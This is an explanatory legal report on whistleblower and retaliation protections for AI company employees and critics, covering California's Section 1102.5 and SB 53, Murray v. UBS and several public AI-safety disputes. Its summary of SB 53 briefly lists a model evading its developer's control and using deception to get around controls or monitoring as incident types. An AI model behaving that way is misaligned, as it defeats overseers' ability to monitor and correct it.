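# Legal Protection for AI Company Employees and Critics: Regulators, Courts and Police

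## The kinds of pressure and the kinds of legal help

People who work at artificial intelligence companies sometimes learn of dangers that outsiders cannot see, while outside critics criticise the same companies in public. Both groups can face pressure for speaking out. In the United States, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, protection comes from several bodies of law that developed separately: employment law, whistleblower statutes, contract law, the law of free speech and defamation, and criminal law. No single statute covers everyone who warns that an AI system is dangerous. A person's legal options depend on their relationship to the company, what they said, whom they told and what form the pressure took.

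In this report, a whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned about through work. A critic is a person who speaks against a company and has no employment tie to it. An adverse action is a harmful act such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay, and it becomes retaliation when someone takes it because of a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and maker all meet a statute's conditions. A true and important report can fail to qualify because it went to the wrong recipient or described a danger that no law forbids.

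### Employment measures, legal measures and crimes

Employment measures include dismissal, demotion and lost pay. Employees of AI companies can also lose equity, since these companies pay staff partly in shares. Shares vest over time, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the unvested part but ordinarily keeps the vested part. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

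The same article, an opinion piece by advocates of stronger whistleblower law, describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The dispute is over why OpenAI dismissed her, which determines whether the dismissal was retaliation.

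A company can also use its lawyers. A demand letter threatens a lawsuit unless the recipient does something, such as delete a post or return documents. A lawsuit might allege defamation or breach of a confidentiality agreement. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can be sent to people who are not parties to the case. Several nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received such subpoenas in 2025. These measures can put pressure on people the company cannot dismiss, and answering them costs money even when the company's position is weak.

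Criminal law covers threats of violence, stalking and break-ins, whoever commits them. The culprit may well be a stranger who read about the dispute, and laws against employer retaliation don't apply to strangers. A manager who threatens to hurt an employee for talking to a regulator has retaliated and has probably also committed a crime, and the employee can take each matter to a different body.

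### Employment at will and its exceptions

Most American jobs are "at will". Section 2922 of California's Labor Code, which Justia reproduces in *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), lets either side end a job that has no fixed term. The employer doesn't need a good reason to fire someone, but it may not do so for a reason the law forbids. *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, the California Chamber of Commerce's advice to employers, warns that at-will status alone is no defence to most claims of wrongful termination or retaliation.

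Some of the forbidden reasons come from statutes. The most important for AI workers is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. Courts have added another exception, which is that an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that offends public policy. Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* traces this exception to *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield*, a 1980 California case. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), a model jury instruction, the worker must prove that the defendant employed and discharged them, and that the alleged violation of public policy motivated the discharge. A worker unfairly dismissed for repeatedly raising safety concerns therefore has a legal claim only if someone can tie the dismissal to a statute or an established public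 policy.

Whistleblower protection is narrow for several reasons. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, starts from freedom of contract, the principle that employers and workers can normally settle their own terms. Whistleblower statutes interfere with that because fear of dismissal would otherwise stop people reporting crimes. Trade secrets are a second reason. If a statute protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, by hiring one of the rival's engineers. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

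These are decent arguments for limiting who may receive a report. They seem weaker as arguments for limiting its content, since a confidential report to a government office about a danger that breaks no law reveals nothing to a competitor. Yet most statutes protect only reports with certain content. Section 1102.5, for example, protects reports that the employer has broken a law or regulation. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that, with a little coaxing, it can help someone make biological weapons. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who took those results to the government unless the release broke a law or regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap for catastrophic risks.

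Some statutes apply a broader test and protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even where no law has been broken. LawAI finds this test in Illinois's general whistleblower statute and in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as a state that protects more than reports of violations. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, because Congress has legislated separately for industries such as railways and food processing.

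Legal help can depend as much on who receives a report as on what it contains. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency and reports inside the company, but other schemes are stricter. In May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of a reward to a woman who had reported misconduct only to her own company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, required her to bring the information to the agency within 120 days of her internal report. That case concerned a reward, but under some schemes an employee who reports only internally can also lose protection from retaliation.

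A claim can also fail because of how or when the employee complained. Rebekah Jones managed Florida's COVID-19 data dashboard until the state dismissed her in 2020. Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, writes that a Florida appeals court ruled against her in July 2026 because she had told her boss she was considering a formal complaint but had not yet filed it. This is her own account of the case, which she brought under a statute for public employees, and her further appeal is pending.

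### Employees, former employees, contractors and critics

Current employees have the most to lose and the most legal protection. Whistleblower statutes are meant for them, and nearly all of these statutes cover an employee who reports a violation of law to an agency.

A company can't fire former employees, but it may still control their equity or sue them over a confidentiality agreement. The California Labor Commissioner's Office accepts retaliation complaints from employees, former employees and job applicants, according to *How to file a retaliation/discrimination complaint*. This mainly helps people who lost their jobs for reporting something while employed. People who first speak up after leaving have less certain protection, because some statutes cover only disclosures made by employees.

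Whistleblower laws often don't protect contractors. LawAI points out that some cover only employees and define "employee" to exclude independent contractors and volunteers. This gap matters in AI because outside specialists test models and may be the first to notice a fault. If the company drops a tester for reporting a fault, the tester may have little protection beyond the terms of the contract.

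Outside critics do not work for the company, so they generally have no retaliation claim, and the Labor Commissioner's categories do not cover them. Constitutional limits on liability for speech protect them, as does the anti-SLAPP motion, a request for early dismissal of a lawsuit that targets speech on a public matter. If someone threatens them, they can go to the police like anyone else.

### Reporting wrongdoing and asking for a remedy

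Reporting wrongdoing to an authority that can act on it is different from asking an authority to remedy retaliation. People often confuse the two, perhaps because both can involve filling out a government form and describing an employer's misconduct.

Suppose an engineer tells the SEC that her company misled investors about a safety test, and the company dismisses her. The SEC's investigation may end in a penalty for the company but leave her without a job. To recover her job or pay, she normally has to bring a separate claim before a body that can order it, within a deadline that usually runs from the dismissal. Some deadlines are very short. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office, workers have thirty days to file a retaliation complaint with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under workplace-safety rules. Someone who waits for the outcome of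 the original report can miss the deadline and lose the claim.

Conversely, an investigator handling a retaliation complaint decides whether the employer punished a worker for a protected disclosure, and can do so without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The danger may go uninvestigated unless the worker reports it separately.

### Regulators, civil courts and police

The bodies that can respond to pressure differ in who runs the case, what somebody has to prove and what can come of it.

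| | Labor regulator | Civil court | Police and prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the case | The agency, once it accepts the complaint | The person who sues, usually through a lawyer | The prosecutor; the victim is a witness |
| What somebody must prove | A breach of a statute the agency enforces, usually as more likely than not | Each element of the claim, usually as more likely than not | Every element of a crime, beyond reasonable doubt |
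| What can follow | Reinstatement, back pay, reversal of a demotion | Money damages; sometimes reinstatement or an order to stop | Arrest and charges; on conviction, prison, probation, a fine or restitution |

A worker who complains to a regulator will not get an advocate. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*, the investigator is a neutral fact-finder who cannot give legal advice. The office holds hearings in very few of these cases, at its sole discretion, but it can subpoena witnesses and documents when it does. The aim is a "make whole" remedy, which puts the worker roughly where they would have been without the retaliation. If the office dismisses the complaint after investigating, the worker may still sue.

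A lawsuit gives the worker far more control, including over whether to settle, but the worker has to find a way to pay for it. A contract may also require arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a trial.

Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and they can decline a case even when the victim wants them to pursue it. A conviction also does not give a fired employee their job back. A person who mainly needs someone kept away can ask a civil court for a restraining order without waiting for a prosecutor to act. The order forbids a named person to contact, approach or harass the person it protects.

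### How often retaliation happens

Good figures on retaliation are scarce. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) estimates the rate at 57–67%. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, working mostly from interviews and press reports. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and 43% concern government bodies.

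The result is a range because the evidence was unclear in some cases. Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) definitely faced retaliation, and counting every unclear case as retaliation raises the figure to 67%. By the same method, 20–30% were unjustly dismissed and 27–37% were harassed, which includes everything from workplace hostility up to, but not including, death threats. Another range, 13–23%, covers those who received death threats, and its lower figure represents four people.

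These figures don't show the risk for an ordinary worker who raises a concern. A random sample from a list of famous cases represents only that list. A case got onto the list only if somebody reported something, the report succeeded, and the case attracted attention. Cases that end in dismissal attract more attention than those that end in a polite meeting, which would push the figure up. But the list also leaves out workers whose employers eased them out quietly and whose complaints went nowhere, which would push it down. These data don't show which effect is larger. Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards successful and famous cases, and the small sample. With 30 cases, chance alone would leave a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way, even if the lists were perfect.

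Half of the whistleblowers in the study first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Legal protection depends partly on who receives the report, so a person can start with a protected disclosure and end with an unprotected one in the same dispute.

### Two public warnings

The AI industry's best-known warnings have gone to the public. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, traces the group to Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms. Six signers withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI.

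The signers wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- a culture that lets staff voice such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
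- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. These were requests to companies. They created no legal right, and ignoring them would not have been illegal.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an even plainer case. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) put the audience at more than 100 million people overnight. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his equity would have begun to vest after six. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast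 its competitors, but that he worried about what the race would lead to.

So Coxon alleged no violation covered by Section 1102.5, and he addressed the public rather than an agency or a manager. If Anthropic had dismissed him for the posts, he would probably have struggled to bring a claim under that section. A retaliation statute would not restore his equity either, since by his own account he gave it up by leaving early. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was still an employee and had a job to lose, but his public reply met the conditions for a protected disclosure no better than Coxon's posts did.

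Publicity can work without legal protection. Izaguirre (2026) reports that, within days of the posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing on AI* (2026). William Saunders, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, had attached it to his testimony before a Senate committee in September 2024 (Saunders, 2024). Some statutes protect what a witness tells an official body, but the content of the testimony can still matter. Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. That is a forecast, so a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not cover it, whether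 made to the council or on X.

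## How a retaliation claim is proved

An employee whose report qualifies for protection still has to prove that the company punished them for making it. The law firm Proskauer reprints a New York judge's jury instructions from *Murray v. UBS*, a whistleblower's case against the Swiss bank, which set out the usual four elements. Trevor Murray had to show that he did something the statute protected, that the bank knew about it, that he suffered an adverse action, and that the protected activity was a contributing factor in that action. Most disputes are about the last element.

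### The four elements and the evidence for them

Documents are usually the best proof of a protected disclosure. California's Section 1102.5 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake about the law is still protected. A dated email that describes the conduct and names the rule is good evidence. An email that only calls a launch reckless is much weaker, because the company can later argue that it was an opinion about a product. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something unlawful, and in that case the useful evidence is the instruction and a written refusal.

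Knowledge can be hard to prove in a large company, because the executive who signs the dismissal letter may never have heard of the report. The jurors in *Murray* raised this in a note to the judge, which is quoted in a later appeal ruling, the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). They asked whether "UBS" meant the person with the final decision or also people who had contributed to it, even by not fighting for Murray. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's reports had affected the decision because of them. On that approach, an employee can link the report to the dismissal through a manager who knew about the report and recommended the dismissal because of it.

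Anonymous reporting makes this element harder to prove. If the company never learned who sent the report, it can't have punished the sender for it. California's Section 1102.5 helps a little, because it also forbids retaliation by an employer that merely believes an employee has disclosed something or may do so. The employee then needs evidence of that belief, such as a message in which managers guess who sent the report.

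A dismissal letter proves the adverse action, but lesser measures can count too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal statute on corporate fraud under which Murray sued, also covers demotion, suspension, threats and harassment. Someone whose manager takes them off a project or cuts their next share grant needs records from before and after their report, such as performance reviews, pay statements and lists of duties.

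The remaining element is the causal link between the report and the dismissal. Managers seldom write down that they are firing someone for a report, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial: a short gap between report and dismissal, reviews that suddenly get worse, milder treatment of colleagues who did the same thing, skipped steps in the disciplinary procedure, or a stated reason that keeps changing. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, the gap may be short only because the employee was already in trouble when they decided to speak up. A former xAI engineer will face this problem in the suit he filed in June 2026, which alleges that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

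### The pretext test and the contributing-factor test

Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a report caused a dismissal. The older one comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case in the US Supreme Court. The worker first makes a basic showing of protected activity, adverse action and some causal link between them. The employer must then offer evidence of a legitimate reason for the action. This burden is light, because the employer doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason was the true one. Finally, the worker must prove that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false explanation that hides the real one.

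The test was designed for workers who have only circumstantial evidence, and it presumes that an employer acts for a single reason, lawful or unlawful. Many dismissals have more than one reason. A manager may be annoyed by a worker's report and also have a fair complaint about missed deadlines.

Under the contributing-factor test, a worker can win even if retaliation was not the employer's only reason for acting. California adopted the test in Section 1102.6 of its Labor Code in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The worker must show that the protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. Sarbanes-Oxley and several other federal statutes have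 nearly identical rules.

Some California courts nonetheless kept applying the pretext test to Section 1102.5 claims for almost two decades. Wallen Lawson, who stocked PPG paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California, brought the case that ended this. He said that his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers had not ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG could avoid buying it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told Moore directly that he wouldn't take part. PPG investigated and told Moore to stop the practice, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later Moore and his own supervisor recommended that PPG fire Lawson, and it did.

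Lawson often missed his sales targets, his evaluation scores had dropped, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan. The trial judge applied the pretext test and ended the whistleblower claim before trial because Lawson had too little evidence that PPG's stated reasons were false. On appeal, the federal judges asked the California Supreme Court which test was right. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022) answered for a unanimous court that Section 1102.6 governs. Under that section, a worker can win even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, as long as a retaliatory reason also contributed.

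PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that employers can raise the same-decision defence before trial, and that a company that thinks the worker's burden is too low should take the matter to the Legislature. That seems the right reading of the statute, though it must be hard to prove anything by clear and convincing evidence without a trial. The ruling settled the test but did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

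### Murray v. UBS

Murray's case shows how much the wording of the contributing-factor test can matter. He joined UBS in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. According to Carrier Management (2024), the bank has said the dismissal was part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs.

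A jury found for Murray in 2017 and awarded him $903,300. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors they must find retaliatory intent. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent in the sense of prejudice or "animus".

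This probably differs from *Lawson* less than it seems to, even though Kruger accepted that California's test requires retaliatory intent. Justice Alito wrote separately in *Murray* that a worker must still show intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court rejected a further requirement to show hostility. A manager who dismisses a whistleblower because his reports are inconvenient has still dismissed him because of the reports, even without ill will.

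The Supreme Court had left UBS's other objections for the Second Circuit, which threw out the verdict again in February 2025, by two votes to one. The majority objected to the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. It held that a contributing factor must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing affects how the dismissal happens, even if it plays no part in the decision to dismiss.

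The distinction is fine, and it's hard to know whether any juror noticed it. Murray still lost his award and a further $1.77 million for legal bills because of it (Claims Journal, *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Tossed Despite US Supreme Court Win*, 2025). He asked the Supreme Court to endorse the broader wording. UBS urged the justices to refuse or, if they took the case, to set a higher bar for whistleblowers (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award*, 2025). The Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025).

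The wording therefore still varies by region. Murray cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that used the broader phrase, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit replied that none of those courts had considered in those decisions whether the phrase belonged in a jury instruction. Kruger also quoted the phrase in *Lawson* when explaining the state test. For now, an AI worker who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley in New York probably has to prove slightly more than one who sues in California.

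The dispute began in 2012, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026). Just after the original verdict, the trial judge urged both sides to settle and warned them of long appeals and a possible retrial, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*. The same judge ordered a full retrial on 19 February 2026 and dismissed the case on 12 March after the two sides settled, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026).

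### Dismissal within 90 days of a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) created a rebuttable presumption in favour of the employee's claim if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the protected activity. A court accepts a rebuttable presumption as true until the other side produces enough evidence against it.

The Legislature wrote the presumption into Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which forbids retaliation for many kinds of activity, and into a section on equal pay, but not into Section 1102.5. Section 98.6 covers whistleblowers through a cross-reference to the chapter that contains Section 1102.5. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* mentions the presumption under Section 98.6 but not under Section 1102.5. A whistleblower who wants the presumption therefore has a reason to rely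 on both sections.

It's also unclear how much a court should presume. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 497*, describes a presumption that the employer's motivation was retaliatory. If that is right, a worker dismissed within 90 days would have shown a contributing factor, and under Section 1102.6 the company would need clear and convincing evidence to avoid liability. *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law*, a guide by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes a narrower presumption that covers only the worker's basic showing, after which the employer can offer a legitimate reason and the worker must prove pretext.

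The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with *Lawson* for claims under Section 1102.5. But an employer can still argue for it under Section 98.6, because *Lawson* interpreted a different section and came before SB 497.

On either reading, the worker must still show that the report was protected. A dismissal on day 91 can still be unlawful, but the worker has to prove the link to the report without the presumption. This gives a badly advised employer a reason to delay a dismissal until the presumption no longer applies.

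### One dismissal under both tests

Suppose a safety engineer at a large AI developer in California has three years of good reviews. On 2 March she emails her director that the company has released a model without a test it promised in its published safety framework. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, and any employee may report a breach, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. On 6 April, five weeks later, the company dismisses her for misconduct, saying she copied confidential test results to her own laptop. She admits this but says half the team does the same.

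The first three elements should give her little trouble. She has the email, the director received it, and she has a dismissal letter.

Under the pretext test, her reviews and the five-week gap would probably get her past the first step. The company would then cite the copying as its reason, and she would have to prove that it was not the real one. Her admission weakens her case. Her best evidence would be that other engineers who copied similar files got only a reminder. If nobody can establish how the company treated the others, she would probably lose, because she has the burden of proof.

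Under the contributing-factor test, she could admit that the copying was a real reason for her dismissal and still win. If the company had to hand over a message in which the director complained to the personnel department about her email and asked it to check her laptop, that would show her report helped cause the dismissal, since nobody would have looked without it. Without such a message, the presumption might still establish that link, because she was dismissed within 90 days.

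The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A clear policy and a record of firing everyone who broke it might be enough, but an unenforced policy would not be. If the jurors think it only slightly more likely than not that the company would have fired her anyway, they must find for her.

| What the evidence shows | Pretext test | Contributing-factor test |
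|---|---|---|
| She copied nothing, and the company knew it | She probably wins | She probably wins |
| She copied files and the report played a part, but nobody knows how the company treats others | She probably loses | She probably wins |
| She copied files and the report played a part, but the company fires everyone it catches copying | She probably loses | She probably loses |

The choice of test matters most in the middle row, where the evidence is limited. Dismissed employees often have little evidence because the company holds most of the records.

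### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, which Gizmodo summarises in *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. According to the newspaper's anonymous sources, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI gave her a discrimination allegation as the reason for her dismissal, and she told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI told the newspaper that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to concerns she had raised at the company. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

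The public facts fit both accounts. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but an employer has to deal with a discrimination complaint whenever it arrives, and a person who objects to a product may also have mistreated a colleague. Outsiders can see almost none of what a court would want to know: when the colleague complained, what the investigation found, who made the decision and whether they knew of her objections, and what OpenAI had done about similar complaints.

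Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That fairly describes what the public can establish, but a person who sues can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Under the contributing-factor test, OpenAI would carry the heavier burden of proof once she had shown that her objections played a part in the dismissal. It probably wouldn't have to prove that she discriminated against anyone, only that it would have dismissed her over the allegation anyway.

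Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, but the press accounts describe a disagreement over policy and don't report that she alleged a breach of any law or regulation. If she didn't, a claim under that section could fail even if she was dismissed solely because of her objections.

### What a successful worker can recover

The remedies differ by statute, but the main ones are:

- Reinstatement, which gives the worker the old job back.
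- Back pay, for earnings lost since the dismissal. The *Murray* jury awarded $653,300, according to Proskauer.
- Front pay, for future earnings when a return to the job isn't practical. Murray got none.
- Damages for harm other than lost money, such as distress. Murray's award included $250,000 for this.
- A civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of Section 1102.5, which SB 497 directs to the worker.
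- Attorney's fees, which a California court may award to a worker who wins under Section 1102.5.
- An injunction, meaning a court order to do something or to stop.

Reinstatement is worth less if the worker has to return to the same manager. LawAI notes that SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the $10,000 civil penalty is less than 0.002% of such a company's annual revenue. An award of legal fees can matter more than reinstatement or the penalty. The $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills was almost twice what the jury gave him.

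A worker on $300,000 a year who is out of work for 18 months has lost $450,000 in pay. Some statutes double back pay, which would make it $900,000. Earnings from a new job normally reduce the loss before any doubling, so someone who finds senior work elsewhere, as Beiermeister has at the investment firm Founders Fund, may have a much smaller claim for lost pay, even if the rest of the case is strong.

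Lost equity is harder to value than lost salary, and for many AI workers it is the larger part of their pay. Shares in a private company have no daily market price. The last funding round provides a figure, but investors often buy shares with better rights than those staff hold, and staff may need the company's permission to sell. Suppose an employee's grant was worth $800,000 at the last round and vests evenly over four years. Eighteen months of lost vesting comes to $300,000 at that price. If the share price later triples, the same shares are worth $900,000, and if the company fails they are worth nothing. The two sides will disagree about which date's price to use, and each will probably hire an expert to defend its choice.

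The worker must also show that the shares would have vested. The company can argue that an at-will employee might have left, or lost the job lawfully, before then. The grant's terms may cancel unvested shares on the last day of work, whatever the reason for leaving, and some also require a sale or public listing before anything vests. An employee dismissed shortly before the first vesting date may own no shares. Section 98.6 provides for "lost wages and work benefits" and doesn't mention equity, so a worker may have to argue that unvested shares count as one or the other. Reinstatement avoids part of the valuation problem because vesting can resume, but the worker still needs an order or settlement that credits the months between dismissal and reinstatement.

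## State law in California, New York and Illinois

Two main whistleblower statutes protect AI company employees in California. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects some employees of the biggest AI developers when they report certain dangers, even those that break no law. New York and Illinois have general statutes that protect workers in any industry who warn of danger.

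### Section 1102.5: people, reports and recipients

Section 1102.5 covers any employee and applies even when reporting problems is part of the job. Otherwise, a company could argue that a safety researcher who flagged a violation was only doing her job. The section also forbids an employer to punish an employee because a relative made a report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects such couples only if they have the same employer.

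The report must concern a breach of a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation. Breaches of European law or of an ordinary company ethics code don't count.

The section protects a report only if it goes to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to another employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. It doesn't mention journalists or social media. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knew about the violation.

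Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates trade secret confidentiality. An AI company might therefore argue that it dismissed someone for the files they attached to a report, not for making the report. SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain no such exception.

### A Labor Commissioner complaint or a lawsuit

A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, or go straight to court. Under section 98.7 of the Labor Code, the worker has one year from the retaliation to complain to the Commissioner. The complaint is free and doesn't require a lawyer. If the Commissioner finds that the company retaliated, the Commissioner can order it to rehire the worker and pay lost wages with interest. If the company disobeys, the Commissioner can take it to court. The Commissioner can also ask a judge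 for a temporary order during the investigation.

A worker can sue without first complaining to the Commissioner. The deadline is generally three years for a claim under Section 1102.5 and two years for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, but the civil penalty may have a one-year deadline. A lawsuit can bring damages for distress and, for the public-policy claim, punitive damages. An investigation can be slow, so a worker who waits for its result could miss the court deadlines.

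### The companies and dangers SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

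In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is probably out of date, because developers have since trained bigger models and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue also counts in deciding whether xAI is large.

The statute's main innovation is to protect some reports of "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

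- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help falls outside the second item, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the federal exclusion, noting that atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still seriously harmed people's health.

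The "single incident" requirement may also exclude many risks. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. Each incident might fall below the threshold even though the total harm far exceeds it.

### What ordinary and covered employees may report

Only a "covered employee" may rely on SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk. This is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four types:

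- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

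Nobody yet knows how many people the definition covers. LawAI thinks a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights is on the list. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer may have to decide whether to report something before a court settles the question.

Section 1102.5 still protects all other employees, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report breaches of SB 53 under that section. Those breaches include missing safety reports, failure to follow a published framework, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The difference in protection between covered employees and others is therefore smaller than readers might assume from the term "covered employee".

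| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a law, including SB 53 | Protected | Protected |
| Catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Not protected | Protected |
| Smaller danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected |
| Outside recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency | The same for a breach of law; only the Attorney General or a federal authority for a catastrophic risk |

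Inside the company, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. Luskin finds it unclear whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The second question hardly matters, since the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

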